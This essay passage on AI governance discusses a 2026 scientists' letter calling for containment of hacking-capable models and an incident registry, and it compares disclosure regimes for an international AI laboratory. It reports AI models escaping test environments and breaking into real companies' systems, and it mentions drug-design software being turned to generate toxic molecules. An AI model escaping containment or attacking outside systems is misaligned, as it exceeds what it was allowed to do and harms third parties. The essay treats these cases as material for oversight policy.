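On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for such a rule for the whole industry. Their letter, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), responded to cases of AI models breaking out of their test environments and attacking other organisations' computers. They asked developers to start by disconnecting models with hacking skills from the internet. They also proposed an international body to set standards for containing models and record failures. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would "eventually" make them public.

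The signatories came from 34 countries, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The list had grown to 499 names by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

InfoCom also gives an example of why developers have to report incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real companies. Two of those companies learned of the attacks from Anthropic. A registry that relied on victims' reports would probably have missed both attacks.

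Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. CNA reports that he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than signs of existential danger. He may be right, but that is a weak argument against a registry, since aviation and nuclear power keep registries to learn from engineering failures.

Governments have begun to discuss something similar. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would cover testing, model releases and incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he raised it with his G7 counterparts in September. The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen,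 thinks the bloc's existing AI law is sufficient.

The letter leaves open how long "eventually" is. International aviation rules are more precise. The country investigating an accident should send a preliminary report to the other countries involved within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. If it misses that date, it should issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. But nobody enforces the deadline, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, has complained that countries published final reports on fewer than half of the accidents between 2018 and 2022.

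The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries, keep a registry of detailed reports on unusual events at nuclear power stations. Regulators in participating countries can read the reports. The public cannot, but the agencies publish a summary of the lessons every few years. Under a comparable rule in the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, inspectors' information would go to the Executive Council in reports that left out as many private and national secrets as possible.

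A sole laboratory could set three deadlines for disclosing a serious failure. It would tell every member state within 24 hours of discovering the failure and give technical details to anyone whose systems were in danger. It would publish a summary within a month, and the full report once engineers had repaired the weakness, or after a year at the latest unless members voted to extend the delay.

People disagree about who should keep the registry. The October signatories would have one body set standards and record failures. Juijn and colleagues would separate these jobs. Their European laboratory would contain a unit for risk assessment and disclosure that passed companies' reports to the right authorities. The unit would stay independent of regulators so that companies were not afraid to report.

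Aviation offers some support for rules that combine openness and secrecy. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, although another agency regulates them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system probably brings in reports of many near misses that people would not admit to the regulator.

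A sole laboratory could not run its own incident registry, because the registry's staff would be reporting on their employer. Laboratory staff could report near misses confidentially to an outside registry, while inspectors with a separate duty handled serious failures. The inspectors would need power to investigate. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency the right to information about an incident's causes, including extensive black-box access to the model.

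### Four findings under four regimes

Suppose the compute threshold is 10^24 FLOP and the laboratory makes four findings in the same week:

- a training method that gives a tenfold gain in efficiency
- an interpretability tool that shows when a model is concealing something
- evidence that a model escaped from its test environment
- a molecule that might treat a common cancer

Under the all-open regime, the laboratory publishes each finding after a short internal review, as CERN does. Under the all-classified regime, only cleared staff who need a finding can see it, and findings stay secret for at least 25 years. The split regime keeps capability research secret and publishes safety research, interpretability and scientific products. Under case-by-case review, a panel has 30 days to confirm the director's decision to hold back a finding. If it does not, the laboratory must publish the finding,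 unless it is a training method, which stays secret until the panel rules. Serious failures go to the registry on the three dates already described.

| Finding | All open | All classified | Split by type | Review with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold efficiency gain | Everyone learns the method within weeks | A few staff know it; member states may learn only that the threshold should fall | Same as all classified, unless staff label it safety research | The panel learns it at once; members hear within a month what the new threshold should be; the public gets the method after the threshold falls |
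| Interpretability tool | Everyone gets it within weeks | Only staff use it | Everyone gets it within weeks, with any design ideas it contains | Everyone gets it within a month; the panel can hold back a design idea |
| Report of a dangerous failure | Everyone learns within weeks, possibly before the repair | Cleared staff know; members and victims learn only if the laboratory chooses to tell them | Everyone learns within weeks if it counts as safety research, or nobody does if it counts as capability research | Members learn within 24 hours; the public gets a summary within a month and the details after the repair |
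| Drug candidate | Everyone learns within weeks | Only staff know, so no hospital can test it | Everyone learns within weeks | Everyone learns within a month; the software that found it stays inside |
| Main failure | The threshold stops working before governments can lower it | Over-classification | Mislabelling | Overload |

The all-open regime fails badly on only one row, but nobody could undo that failure. Governments would have to lower the threshold to 10^23 FLOP on the day of publication to cancel out the gain. If they took six months, anyone with enough chips could lawfully train a model that the treaty was meant to prevent during that time.

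Complete openness could also delay the drug. Companies rarely pay for trials of a molecule they cannot patent, so the laboratory would have to apply for a patent before publishing, which would take a few weeks or months. It would also have to decide whether to publish the software that designed the drug. A molecule that treats cancer is usually safe to publish, but the software may not be, because it could also be used to design poisons. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that when it set its drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, the software generated 40,000 in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

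Complete classification would fail on the other three rows. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a congressional committee that perhaps half of classified information was over-classified. Officials have little reason to correct this, because they may lose their jobs for releasing a harmful secret but are rarely punished for keeping a harmless one. Even a laboratory that favored secrecy would probably have to make an exception for drugs, since doctors and patients need to know what they are testing.

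Classification would not prevent leaks. Early in 2023 a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. Executives told staff that April but not the public, which learned of it from the *New York Times* in July 2024. When a classified finding is stolen, the people who might defend against it still don't have access to it. Classifying less would let the laboratory guard its remaining secrets more carefully.

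Splitting findings by type takes less work because most of them need no individual review, but it depends on honest and accurate labels. Suppose the laboratory makes ten findings a year that would seriously help outsiders train stronger models, and staff wrongly label 5 per cent of them as safety research. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of publishing at least one of these findings in a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Over five years it is about 92 per cent.

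Some of these mistakes would be deliberate or half-deliberate. Managers could also label safety findings as capability findings to keep them secret. They could do this with an embarrassing escape, for example, because it shows what the model can do. Narrower categories would help. Instead of releasing everything that staff called safety, a rule could name some of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues examined, such as methods for verifying the treaty.

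Case-by-case review handles all four findings best in theory, but it would require much more work. The American flu board would have missed a 30-day deadline. A laboratory producing 200 papers a year would send the panel about 17 a month. If staff sent only the tenth they had doubts about, the panel would have 20 a year, which seems manageable, but a mislabelled paper might never reach it. Random checks on papers staff had marked harmless would catch some of these errors and discourage deliberate mislabelling.

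A panel that expected to miss its deadline might vote for secrecy simply to stop automatic publication, and the laboratory would gradually come to classify everything. Giving every decision to classify an expiry date would limit the damage, as would publishing how many findings the panel had withheld, of what general kind, and for how long. Member states and the public could then see whether secrecy was growing without reading the withheld findings.

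The split regime and case-by-case review could also work together. Each type of finding would have a default, and the panel would handle only requests for exceptions and random checks. The tool and the drug would be published without a panel decision, and the failure report would follow the registry's dates. The panel could then spend its month on the tenfold gain, deciding what the new threshold should be and how many inspectors should know the reason for it.
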